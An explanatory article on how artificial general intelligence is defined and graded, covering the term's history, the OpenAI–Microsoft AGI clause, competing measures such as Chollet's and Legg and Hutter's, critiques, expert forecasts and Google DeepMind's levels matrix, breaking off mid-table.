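# Levels of artificial general intelligence: definitions, tests, and the place of world models and metacognition

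## What AGI means and why people grade it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) with a breadth of ability comparable to a human's. A chess program can only play chess, while an AGI could take up bookkeeping, draft a legal brief or learn an unfamiliar board game, roughly as a person could. Beyond that, researchers disagree about which abilities count, how good a system has to be at them and which people it has to match. Companies have added definitions that suit their contracts and mission statements. Since 2023, several research groups have used levels or scores to grade a system's progress toward AGI instead of asking whether it qualifies.

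### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would upset the balance between military powers. Late in the paper, Gubrud defined this kind of AI as systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and "are usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such a system could replace people in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, and it did not have to be conscious. Later writers often repeat the definition without this context. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote it without the words "industrial or military", which makes it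 sound more like a remark about minds than it was.

The same phrase turned up independently a few years later. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for a better title. Shane Legg, a former employee who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. Goertzel disliked the obvious alternative, "strong AI", because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and because philosophers already used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. He had doubts about "general" too, since no real intelligence is totally general and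 every system will be better at some problems than at others.

The book, published in the mid-2000s, described AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones their makers had not prepared them for. Gubrud's definition instead depends on whether a machine can do a person's job. People still use the term in both ways.

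Companies mostly took up the first. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition did no harm in a mission statement, but OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, required someone to determine when AGI had been reached. For years it included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could make that decision until October 2025. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a news report that a 2023 agreement between the companies instead defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. The next version, which OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, required an independent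 panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI.

In April 2026 the two companies dropped the clause. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). A person familiar with Microsoft's position said, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty" (The Irish Times, *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, 2026). The day before the change, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It keeps AGI as the company's mission but does not define the term, and uses it twice, compared with twelve times in the charter.

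### Why a yes or a no stopped working

A sharp line between AGI and everything else caused little trouble while every system was far below it, but by 2023 that had changed. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word of a text, and this training left them able to write, translate, code and answer questions on almost any subject, though not always well. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that year that AGI had already arrived. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind disagreed in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They judged the same models about as good as a typical skilled adult at short essays and simple coding, but closer to an unskilled person at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

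Both sides had the facts right but disagreed about how much weight breadth should carry when the quality is poor. Further testing of those models could not have settled that, and better models have not settled it either. In September 2026, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions several years ago but still lacks faculties that others require. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, requires a system that learns from far less text than a language model needs. That same month, executives at OpenAI and Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that they did not name a definition, a test or a threshold.

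Morris and colleagues modeled their levels of AGI on the levels used for automated driving. The term "self-driving" had been similarly unclear, covering everything from cruise control to cars with no one in the driver's seat. SAE International, an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards, replaced it with six levels. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) runs from Level 0, no automation, through driver assistance and partial, conditional and high automation to Level 5, full automation. According to SAE International, levels make clear what the human driver still has to do, help lawmakers specify which vehicles a rule covers, and give engineers, lawyers and journalists a stable shorthand. Morris and colleagues wanted similar named stages for AGI, each with its own tests and risks, so that people could discuss progress without first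 agreeing on an endpoint.

The analogy is limited because the driving levels define who is responsible for what, while the main AGI levels rank systems by how well they perform. A driver who ignores the road while a Level 1 cruise control is running still has the role of driver, and a system designed to do all the driving within certain limits stays at Level 4 even if it drives badly. Morris and colleagues have a separate scale for autonomy, which is closer to the SAE one. The analogy works better for systems whose level varies with use. SAE levels apply to whichever driving feature is switched on, so one car can operate at Level 1 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on another, and an AI system can likewise rank high on one task and low on the next.

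Grading AGI still leaves sharp lines, since six levels have five boundaries and people can argue over each. But the disagreements are smaller, because two people who place a system one level apart agree on roughly where it is.

### The vocabulary of grading

Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate about nearly everything. Performance and generality are separate dimensions, but generality depends on the performance threshold chosen. Suppose a system outperforms 95% of skilled adults at translation, 80% at summarising, 60% at coding, 30% at planning a trip and 10% at reading charts. It meets a 50% threshold on three of the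 five tasks, but a 90% threshold on only one. Anyone who calls a system "general" therefore needs to state the threshold as well as the tasks.

Those figures are percentiles, meaning the share of a group that the system outperforms, so they depend on the group. The group's scores, on the same tasks under the same conditions, are the human baseline. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare a system's English writing only with that of fluent, literate people. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This choice can change a result greatly. Suppose that one adult in ten reads Portuguese, and that a translation system outperforms half of those readers. The system is at the 50th percentile of Portuguese readers but the 95th percentile of all adults, because out of every 100 adults it outperforms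 the 90 who cannot read Portuguese and five of the ten who can.

AI systems tend to have jagged profiles, far above the norm in some areas and far below it in others, like a school report with top marks in mathematics and a fail in geography. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* cites Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that leading models can solve complex mathematical problems and still struggle with "some very dumb problems". Averages hide this unevenness. The invented system above averages 55, which describes its coding fairly but few of its other abilities. People disagree about whether a jagged system could count as AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in the same article that he expects AGI that is "still going to be jagged", but with even its weakest abilities good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. Burnell and colleagues are more concerned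 about the weaknesses, because a system with a serious weakness in even one basic faculty will probably fail at some things that most people can do.

A capability-based definition of AGI looks only at what a system can do, while a process-based one also requires something of how the system does it, for instance that it understands, is conscious, or works as a brain does. Morris and colleagues chose a capability-based definition, arguing that capabilities are easier to measure and matter more for a system's effects on the world, and that scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. The distinction is not always clear. They read Gubrud's phrase about the brain's complexity as partly a demand on process, but Gubrud's next sentence allows that such systems need not be modelled on the brain. Capability tests can also mislead if a system has seen the answers beforehand,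 which is one reason why Burnell and colleagues want tests built from unpublished questions.

That worry is about construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. A mathematics exam full of long word problems partly tests reading when it is given to children in their second language. The $100 billion test in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement has the same weakness, since a company could conceivably earn that much from a few narrow products. Ecological validity, by contrast, is whether the tasks in a test resemble tasks that people value in real life. Repeating a string of digits backwards may measure short-term memory well, but it isn't something people need to do. Remembering what six people at a table have ordered is harder to score but closer to how people use memory.

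### World models and metacognition

World models and metacognition come up often in arguments about what current systems lack. A world model is an internal model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. For example, someone who sees a cup near the edge of a table can predict, without touching it, that a push will knock it off and roughly where it will land.

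Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. A person uses it when they realize they can't remember the date of a treaty and look it up instead of guessing. Morris and colleagues count metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a human for help, as prerequisites for generality, although their definition does not otherwise depend on how a system works internally.

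### What a claim has to specify

Suppose somebody announces that a new system "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Given the system and the sentence, what must the speaker specify before the sentence can be true or false? Quite a lot, as it turns out:

- Which tasks count as work. Plumbing is economically valuable. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean physical labour, because the company closed its robotics research in 2021, but the charter's definition does not exclude it.
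- What "most" is a share of. Most occupations, most hours worked and most wages paid are three different quantities.
- Which humans, and whether a tie is enough. Fortune paraphrased OpenAI's definition as doing most valuable *cognitive* tasks "as well or better than a human", which lowers the bar twice in one sentence.
- What the system includes. Most models now run inside a harness, the software that gives them memory, tools and access to a task. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole package, while admitting that this is a little like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.
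- Whether the system has to be doing the work already or only be able to. Law or custom may keep a capable machine out of a job.
- How many attempts it gets, because the same system can succeed at a long task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday.

A claim that met these demands would be less exciting. One example would be that a named system, running in a named harness, scored above the median of 1,000 adults with a secondary education on at least 90 of 100 unpublished office tasks. The scores would come from the system's first attempt at each task, with the same instructions and tools as the adults had. If the system beat the median on only 84 tasks, the claim would be false. If it reached 90, people could still disagree about whether it deserved to be called AGI, and the answer would depend largely on whether those were the right 100 tasks.

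## Deciding what a definition should measure

Choosing the right 100 tasks requires first deciding what they should measure. Researchers have proposed at least five quantities: how many human mental abilities a system matches, how much paid work it can do, how efficiently it learns, how much reward it earns across every environment a computer could simulate, and how many different things it can attempt. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions by whether a system must do the tasks straight away or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include any task at all, any important task, or only those humans can do.

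### Human cognitive abilities

Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, set a higher standard in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview with Google's James Manyika. He defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. The case for using people as the reference is that the human brain is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. Hassabis argues that until a machine matches everything we know brains can do, we can't be sure it is fully general.

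The gap between "typically" and "all" is large, since most people can plan a holiday but very few can compose a great symphony. Hassabis wants AGI to be capable of both, and has proposed an "Einstein test" in which a system trained only on what people knew by 1910 would have to come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He said in the interview that current systems would clearly fail. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind suggests a reason in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026). Language models are good at finding patterns in data and are quickly getting better at formal proof, but Einstein had to invent new premises when few observations pointed to them. Hassabis similarly distinguishes solving a hard problem from posing one worth solving. On this view, a system would show the missing creativity by coming up with a conjecture as good as the famous ones,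 rather than by proving one of them, however difficult the proof.

The test's organisers would have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training text, and the exact cutoff year matters. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), Hassabis gave the cutoff as 1911 instead of 1910 at the 2026 AI Impact Summit. Einstein published a calculation of how gravity bends light in 1911, so a system that had read it would start closer to the answer. It is also unclear what a pass would prove. At the summit, Hassabis said that a system that passed would be AGI, but in the interview he wanted to see several inventions on that scale before a system could even be a candidate, followed by an exhaustive search for gaps in its abilities.

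Nearly everyone who has ever lived would fail the Einstein test, which makes it an odd measure of human-level intelligence. Hassabis answers that the reference is the design of the human brain, not any particular person, and that great scientists and artists share that design with everyone else. His answer is coherent, but accepting it means no longer comparing a system with a sample of people, since a thousand adults are unlikely to include an Einstein. Anyone who adopts this definition has to choose between measuring a system against the abilities of a typical person and measuring it against the achievements of the whole species.

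### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter avoids that choice by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Work has a price, so in principle someone can add up its value. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the idea to the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's 2005 proposal for an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of people's jobs that machines can do acceptably. A government planning unemployment insurance would find that fraction far more useful than a score on puzzles. A definition based on work may also be close to what most people mean by AGI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng believes that the public takes the term to mean computers as intelligent as people, able to do most or all knowledge work (Ng, 2026).

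Economic value is a poor measure of intelligence. Morris and colleagues point out that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear economic value. They also note that creative people sell books and films, and that emotional intelligence helps a chief executive succeed. But these examples cover only paid work. Someone who looks after an ill parent at home uses patience, planning and judgement, and earns nothing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that a definition based on economic value treats such work as worth less, which is a moral judgement and not a technical one.

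Prices also change when machines improve. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun recalls that people once made careers out of filling in logarithm tables. Computers now do that job, so it is no longer worth paying anyone to do it. If economists redrew the list of valuable work every year, the jobs that machines had taken over would keep dropping off it, and machines might never do "most" of the work listed. Fixing the list at a stated year avoids this problem.

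Goldfeder and colleagues make the related complaint that anyone applying the charter's definition has to test a system on an ever-growing set of tasks. Their table of failed definitions lists the charter's sentence twice, with a different fault each time. One entry attributes it to OpenAI and the other to Morris and colleagues, who had only quoted it.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and probably used abilities that would help with other things. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill may mostly reflect the intelligence of its programmers. A program can even play perfect tic-tac-toe by checking every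 possible continuation, without having learned anything.

Suppose that two systems each file 90% of a new kind of invoice correctly, one after seeing 10,000 examples and the other after seeing 20. An ordinary test gives them the same score. Chollet would give the second a much higher one, because he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. In simplified form, the credit for each task is

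generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it learns from during training. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that training. If one system needs five times as much prior knowledge and experience as another to reach the same skill on an equally unfamiliar task, it scores a fifth as high. If the task closely resembles the training examples, the numerator is near zero, so even a perfect performance scores almost nothing. The full measure also weights each task by the value of the skill reached, and averages over tasks and possible courses of training.

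Chollet wants tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system. Otherwise developers can solve the tasks themselves and program in the solutions, and the test measures the developers rather than the system. He distinguishes several degrees of generalisation. A program that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs after seeing many labelled ones is merely robust. A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen is flexible. Humans go further and handle entirely new kinds of tasks, which Chollet calls extreme generalisation. He built a set of puzzles on these principles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and ARC-AGI-3 is a later version. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that under Chollet's definition, a more efficient learner can pick up a broader range of skills, so general intelligence becomes a matter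 of degree with no particular point at which it begins.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. There is also a practical objection. A hospital that buys a system to read X-rays wants accurate readings and has little reason to care whether the system needed a thousand training images or a million. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when people want only the task exactly as specified. His measure is for systems that have to cope with situations their makers did not plan for. Most jobs eventually involve such situations, but a system that scores low on his measure can still be extremely useful.

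### Reward across all computable environments

Legg has also co-written a far more abstract definition, one that makes no reference to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 earlier definitions of intelligence into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

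- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
- E is the set of all computable environments: every world, game or puzzle that a computer program could run, with rewards that never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
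- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most and the infinite sum stays finite.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns 0.8 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.100. A generalist that earns 0.5 in the simplest and 0.9 in each of the other two scores about 0.063 + 0.028 + 0.001 = 0.092. The specialist scores higher, although most people would call the generalist more intelligent. With infinitely many environments, a specialist would lose much more by failing outside its specialty, but the simplest environments would still dominate the total.

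No one can calculate the real score. To establish K, someone would have to show that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some shorter candidates will run for an extremely long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. A researcher who finds a shorter program therefore can't, in general, know whether it is the shortest. There are also infinitely many environments to test, and some never end. Chollet's measure has the same difficulty because he also defines his terms using the lengths of shortest programs.

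Legg and Hutter acknowledged that their definition was not yet a usable test. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness tried an approximation that used randomly generated programs as environments. The result depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This difference matters when the programs are very short.

Goldfeder and colleagues raise the deeper objection that no system with finite resources could do well in so many environments. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem supports their objection less than it seems to, because it gives every problem equal weight, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure favours simple environments, which have patterns an agent can learn. Some agents therefore do better than others on that measure. But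 the point about finite resources still holds, and it makes the formula more useful for clarifying what perfect generality would be than for deciding whether a company has built it.

The formula's main advantage is that it can, in principle, rank any two agents, including ones unlike anything that has evolved. A definition based only on whether a machine matches or outperforms people could not rank two machines that both far exceed human ability in every respect.

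### Breadth alone

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig require none of these mechanisms. They called the language models of 2023 AGIs because the models could discuss a huge range of topics, carry out many kinds of task, handle images as well as text, work in several languages and pick up a new task from a few examples. In a 2026 interview with Musser, Agüera y Arcas went further and suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. A model trained to predict the next word has to learn a lot about the world, and there is then no obvious limit to what someone can ask it to do. Language does not play this role in people, who can lose the ability to speak after brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess.

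Morris and colleagues object that generality has to come with some level of performance, but Agüera y Arcas treats the two as separate questions. Goertzel, who expected machines to pass human ability eventually, gives the second view some support by calling the human level "an arbitrary point". But under a definition with no minimum performance, a program that answers every question in every language, always wrongly, would count as general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig clearly had something better in mind, so they were relying on a threshold without stating it.

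Goertzel also isn't persuaded that breadth is enough. After using OpenAI's new Astra model in September 2026, he told Musser that he could do everything it did, only more slowly, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

### One office system, five verdicts

A system could beat the median office worker on 90 of 100 common office tasks, such as writing reports, reconciling accounts and scheduling meetings, but forget everything at the end of each session. If a colleague corrected a mistake on Monday, the system would make it again on Tuesday.

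Hassabis would reject a system that doesn't continually learn, because he considers this one of the gaps in language models and wants a system without such gaps. Under Legg and Goertzel's wording, the result depends on which tasks are chosen. The system fails if they include getting better at a job over several months, which people typically do, but nobody will notice the problem if every task fits into an afternoon.

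Whether the system meets the charter's definition depends partly on which work is counted. Suppose that office tasks account for 45% of all wages, divided equally among the 100 tasks. The system outperforms people at 90% of that 45%, or about 40% of paid work, which is not "most". If physical labour is excluded and the remaining work accounts for 60% of wages, office tasks make up three quarters of the remaining work. The system's share rises to about 67%, which is "most". Someone could still argue that a system that needs a new briefing every morning is not "highly autonomous".

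For Chollet, the 90 tasks are weak evidence, because the system may have seen thousands of similar ones in training. Learning an unfamiliar accounting package would be a better test. A new employee and the system might both learn it from ten worked examples. The employee needs the examples only once, while the system needs them again at the start of every session, which at one session a day comes to 2,500 examples over 250 working days. The system may learn very well within a session, but it can't learn any skill that takes longer than one session.

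Legg and Hutter's formula would give the office work almost no weight. A program that simulated a whole office, with its staff and software, might need millions of bits, and each bit halves the weight. Most of the score would come from tiny abstract games. Forgetting would reduce the system's reward in any game that depended on something from before its last reset, but nobody could say by how much.

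The system is clearly an AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, because they applied the term to models that were much worse at office work.

An engineer might try to fix the problem by adding a notebook to the harness, so that the system could save notes and reread them the next day. If the notes stopped it from repeating mistakes, it would do better in any test of paid work lasting several weeks. Chollet would ask whether the notes let it acquire new skills or only look up old facts. A test with short, separate tasks would not measure either ability.

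### Objections to AGI as a goal

Some researchers would rather not choose among these definitions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that "intelligence", like "health", both describes something and approves of it. Any definition of AGI therefore includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having, even if it is presented as a neutral measure. Their example is that Morris and colleagues chose not to require physical tasks. Making a cup of coffee is no harder to score than writing an essay, so leaving it out expresses a preference for mental work over physical work. Morris and colleagues noted that most definitions leave out physical tasks and that robots lag behind other AI. The lag in robotics is a weak reason to drop a coffee test, since it only suggests that machines would fail it.

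*Unsocial Intelligence* argues that people should state such judgements openly and give more of the public a say in them, rather than treat them as flaws. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a later paper written with a larger group, is more critical. It identifies six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argues that talk of AGI worsens them all. For instance, because everybody uses the same word, people assume they agree when they do not. Vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute, and a promise of generality lets developers put off deciding what a tool is for. The paper lists eight things that researchers mean by "generality", from the variety of tasks a system performs to whether its results surprise people.

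The group criticizes definitions based on economic value for reducing social questions to money, and those based on universal intelligence for claiming a neutrality they lack. The second criticism is fair, because giving simple environments the most weight is a judgment about what matters, even when it is expressed as an exponent. The group also has doubts about ARC, because in practice it has become another leaderboard on which laboratories compete for headlines. The group would replace the single goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people.

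Chollet had already answered part of this by arguing that a field that avoids explicit definitions ends up working from hidden ones, as AI did when it spent decades trying to beat people at board games. He and the critics agree that vagueness does harm, and the critics acknowledge that Morris and colleagues avoided the false appearance of consensus. The critics' argument is strongest against making AGI the only aim of a whole field. It is weaker against using a definition to judge a company's announcement, because the company has already used the word and whoever judges the claim needs some way to test it.

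LeCun objects to the "general" in AGI. He said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. Evolution equipped us for the problems our ancestors faced, and we seem general to ourselves because we can't perceive what we are missing. His favourite evidence is that a $30 gadget can beat almost anyone at chess, because human memory is too small to search through many possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, add that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

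Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that a finite brain has to specialise to some extent, but said its design could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that enough time, memory and data are never available, and they argue that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems under real limits.

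Both sides are right about the brain, and they disagree less than their tone suggests. They agree that no finite system can do everything and that humans learn an impressive range of things, but they disagree about whether to call that range "general". Chollet took a middle position in 2019, calling human cognition general "in a limited sense" because the range of tasks is a human one. He also set aside the no free lunch theorem, which LeCun relies on, because it covers every conceivable problem, including those that no one could practically face in our universe.

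The dispute matters less for grading systems than one might expect. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, and is working toward this with an architecture based on a world model. He would call the result human-level AI. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a new target, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do and can also do useful things we can't. They focus on the speed of learning, which they say is easier to measure than performance on everything. But somebody still has to decide what counts as important, which was also the hard part of OpenAI's definition.

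### How the definition changes the forecast

People who mean different things by AGI expect it at different times, even within Google. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president there, thinks it arrived with language models. Legg said in December 2025 that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028 (The Decoder). Hassabis told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026), and later gave a range of five to ten years. Some of this disagreement is about the speed of progress, but much of it is about whether AGI must have all human cognitive abilities or only many of them.

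A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts shows how much the wording of a definition can matter. The median forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the forecasts were 69 years apart. AI Impacts could not explain the gap and thought it might be an effect of the framing. Both dates are now mostly of historical interest, but there is no sign that forecasts have become less sensitive to wording.

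The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more careful attempt. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts, together with "superforecasters" chosen for their record of accurate predictions, about an AGI that meets two conditions:

- It is commercially available and can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each one.
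- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. If it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Quoting "2050" alone makes the experts sound too confident, because it leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance of a date by 2050 gives roughly 40%, although medians do not strictly combine that way.

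The imaginary office system would not meet this demanding standard, because beating the median worker is well short of the 90th percentile. A system that met the standard in every non-physical occupation except one would also fail. The same panel gave much earlier dates for a narrower milestone, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert put this at 2030 and the median superforecaster at 2028. Even these dates may have been too late. Experts expected the length of task that AI could do with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and on May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR measured a new Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

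A footnote in the institute's own report gives a second definition of AGI, which dates the milestone to the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but covering "the vast majority" of tasks is easier than covering 90% of the tasks in every occupation. The two definitions could be met years apart, and it is not obvious which would be met first.

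## Placing a system on Google DeepMind's levels

Definitions of AGI that require different degrees of ability can coexist if each marks a different stage, which is partly why Morris and colleagues built their levels. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's kind of AGI, which existed by 2023, at Level 1. Legg's machine that can do what people typically do fits best at Level 2, and OpenAI's charter definition fits best at Level 4. Morris and colleagues published the framework at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024 and have revised it slightly since.

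Placing a system on the levels takes four steps. An evaluator chooses a set of tasks, finds out what share of skilled people the system outperforms on each, counts the tasks on which it reaches each threshold, and assigns the highest level that it reaches on most of them. How much autonomy to give the system is a separate decision. DeepMind's paper leaves parts of the first and last steps open, and the evaluator's choices there can move the result by a full level.

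### Six principles for choosing what to test

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from nine earlier definitions and tests of AGI.

1. Look at capabilities, not processes, which are harder to check. The authors allow that research into the inner workings of models may one day make measures of process practical.
2. Require both generality and performance, because breadth counts for little if the results are often wrong.
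3. Include cognitive tasks and the metacognitive ones that generality depends on, but not physical ones, at which machines lag. A system might turn out to need a body to learn some things about the world, but the body would then be a route to AGI and not part of its definition.
4. Test potential, not deployment. A system that can do a job counts even if law, custom or safety concerns keep it out of that job.
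5. Choose tasks that people value, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons. This may mean dropping some traditional AI tests whose main attraction is that a computer can mark them.
6. Describe the path, not a single endpoint, so that each level has its own tests, risks and ways for people to work with the system.

The fourth and fifth principles can conflict. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best pictures. Testing potential alone would give it the higher rating, but Morris and colleagues prefer tests that approximate performance in real use. A sensible compromise is to allow tests of unreleased systems but have ordinary users operate them.

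### The matrix

The levels classify systems by both performance and generality. "Narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. The examples are Google DeepMind's own and date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
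| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that followed typed instructions about toy blocks | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; language models at short essays and simple coding | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
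| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None; the authors call this artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

Level 4 used to be called "Virtuoso". Morris and colleagues took the new name from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI. The threshold did not change, so "Virtuoso AGI" in an older paper means the same thing. Shah and colleagues use Level 4 to limit their scope. They plan for systems at the 99th percentile and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

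Level 0 does not really belong on a scale of performance. A calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic, so on performance alone it would be at Level 5 with Stockfish. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because it isn't AI, which is a judgement about process. This rarely causes problems, since people are unlikely to claim that a calculator is AGI.

Level 1 ranges from the performance of an unskilled person to just below that of the median skilled adult. A system that drafts contracts slightly worse than the median lawyer is therefore at the same level as one that drafts them only as well as someone who has never read a contract.

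The top level is hard to establish for a different reason. If anyone has ever scored full marks on an exam, that exam can't show that a system outperforms everyone. Other tasks make the level too easy to reach. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might communicate with animals. No human can do this in the relevant sense, so a system that translated whale song badly would still count as superhuman at that task.

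### Counting 100 tasks

Suppose an evaluator gives a system 100 tasks. The system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 70 of them, at least the 90th on 40 of those 70, and at least the 99th on 10 of those 40. On the other 30, it does at least as well as an unskilled person.

If "most" means more than half, the system is Competent, because 70 tasks are enough for Level 2 and 40 are too few for Level 3. If "most" means 90%, then 70 tasks are too few for Level 2 and the system is only Emerging. The same scores give four different levels as the required share rises:

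| Share of tasks required | Level |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Exceptional |
| 11% to 40% | Expert |
| 41% to 70% | Competent |
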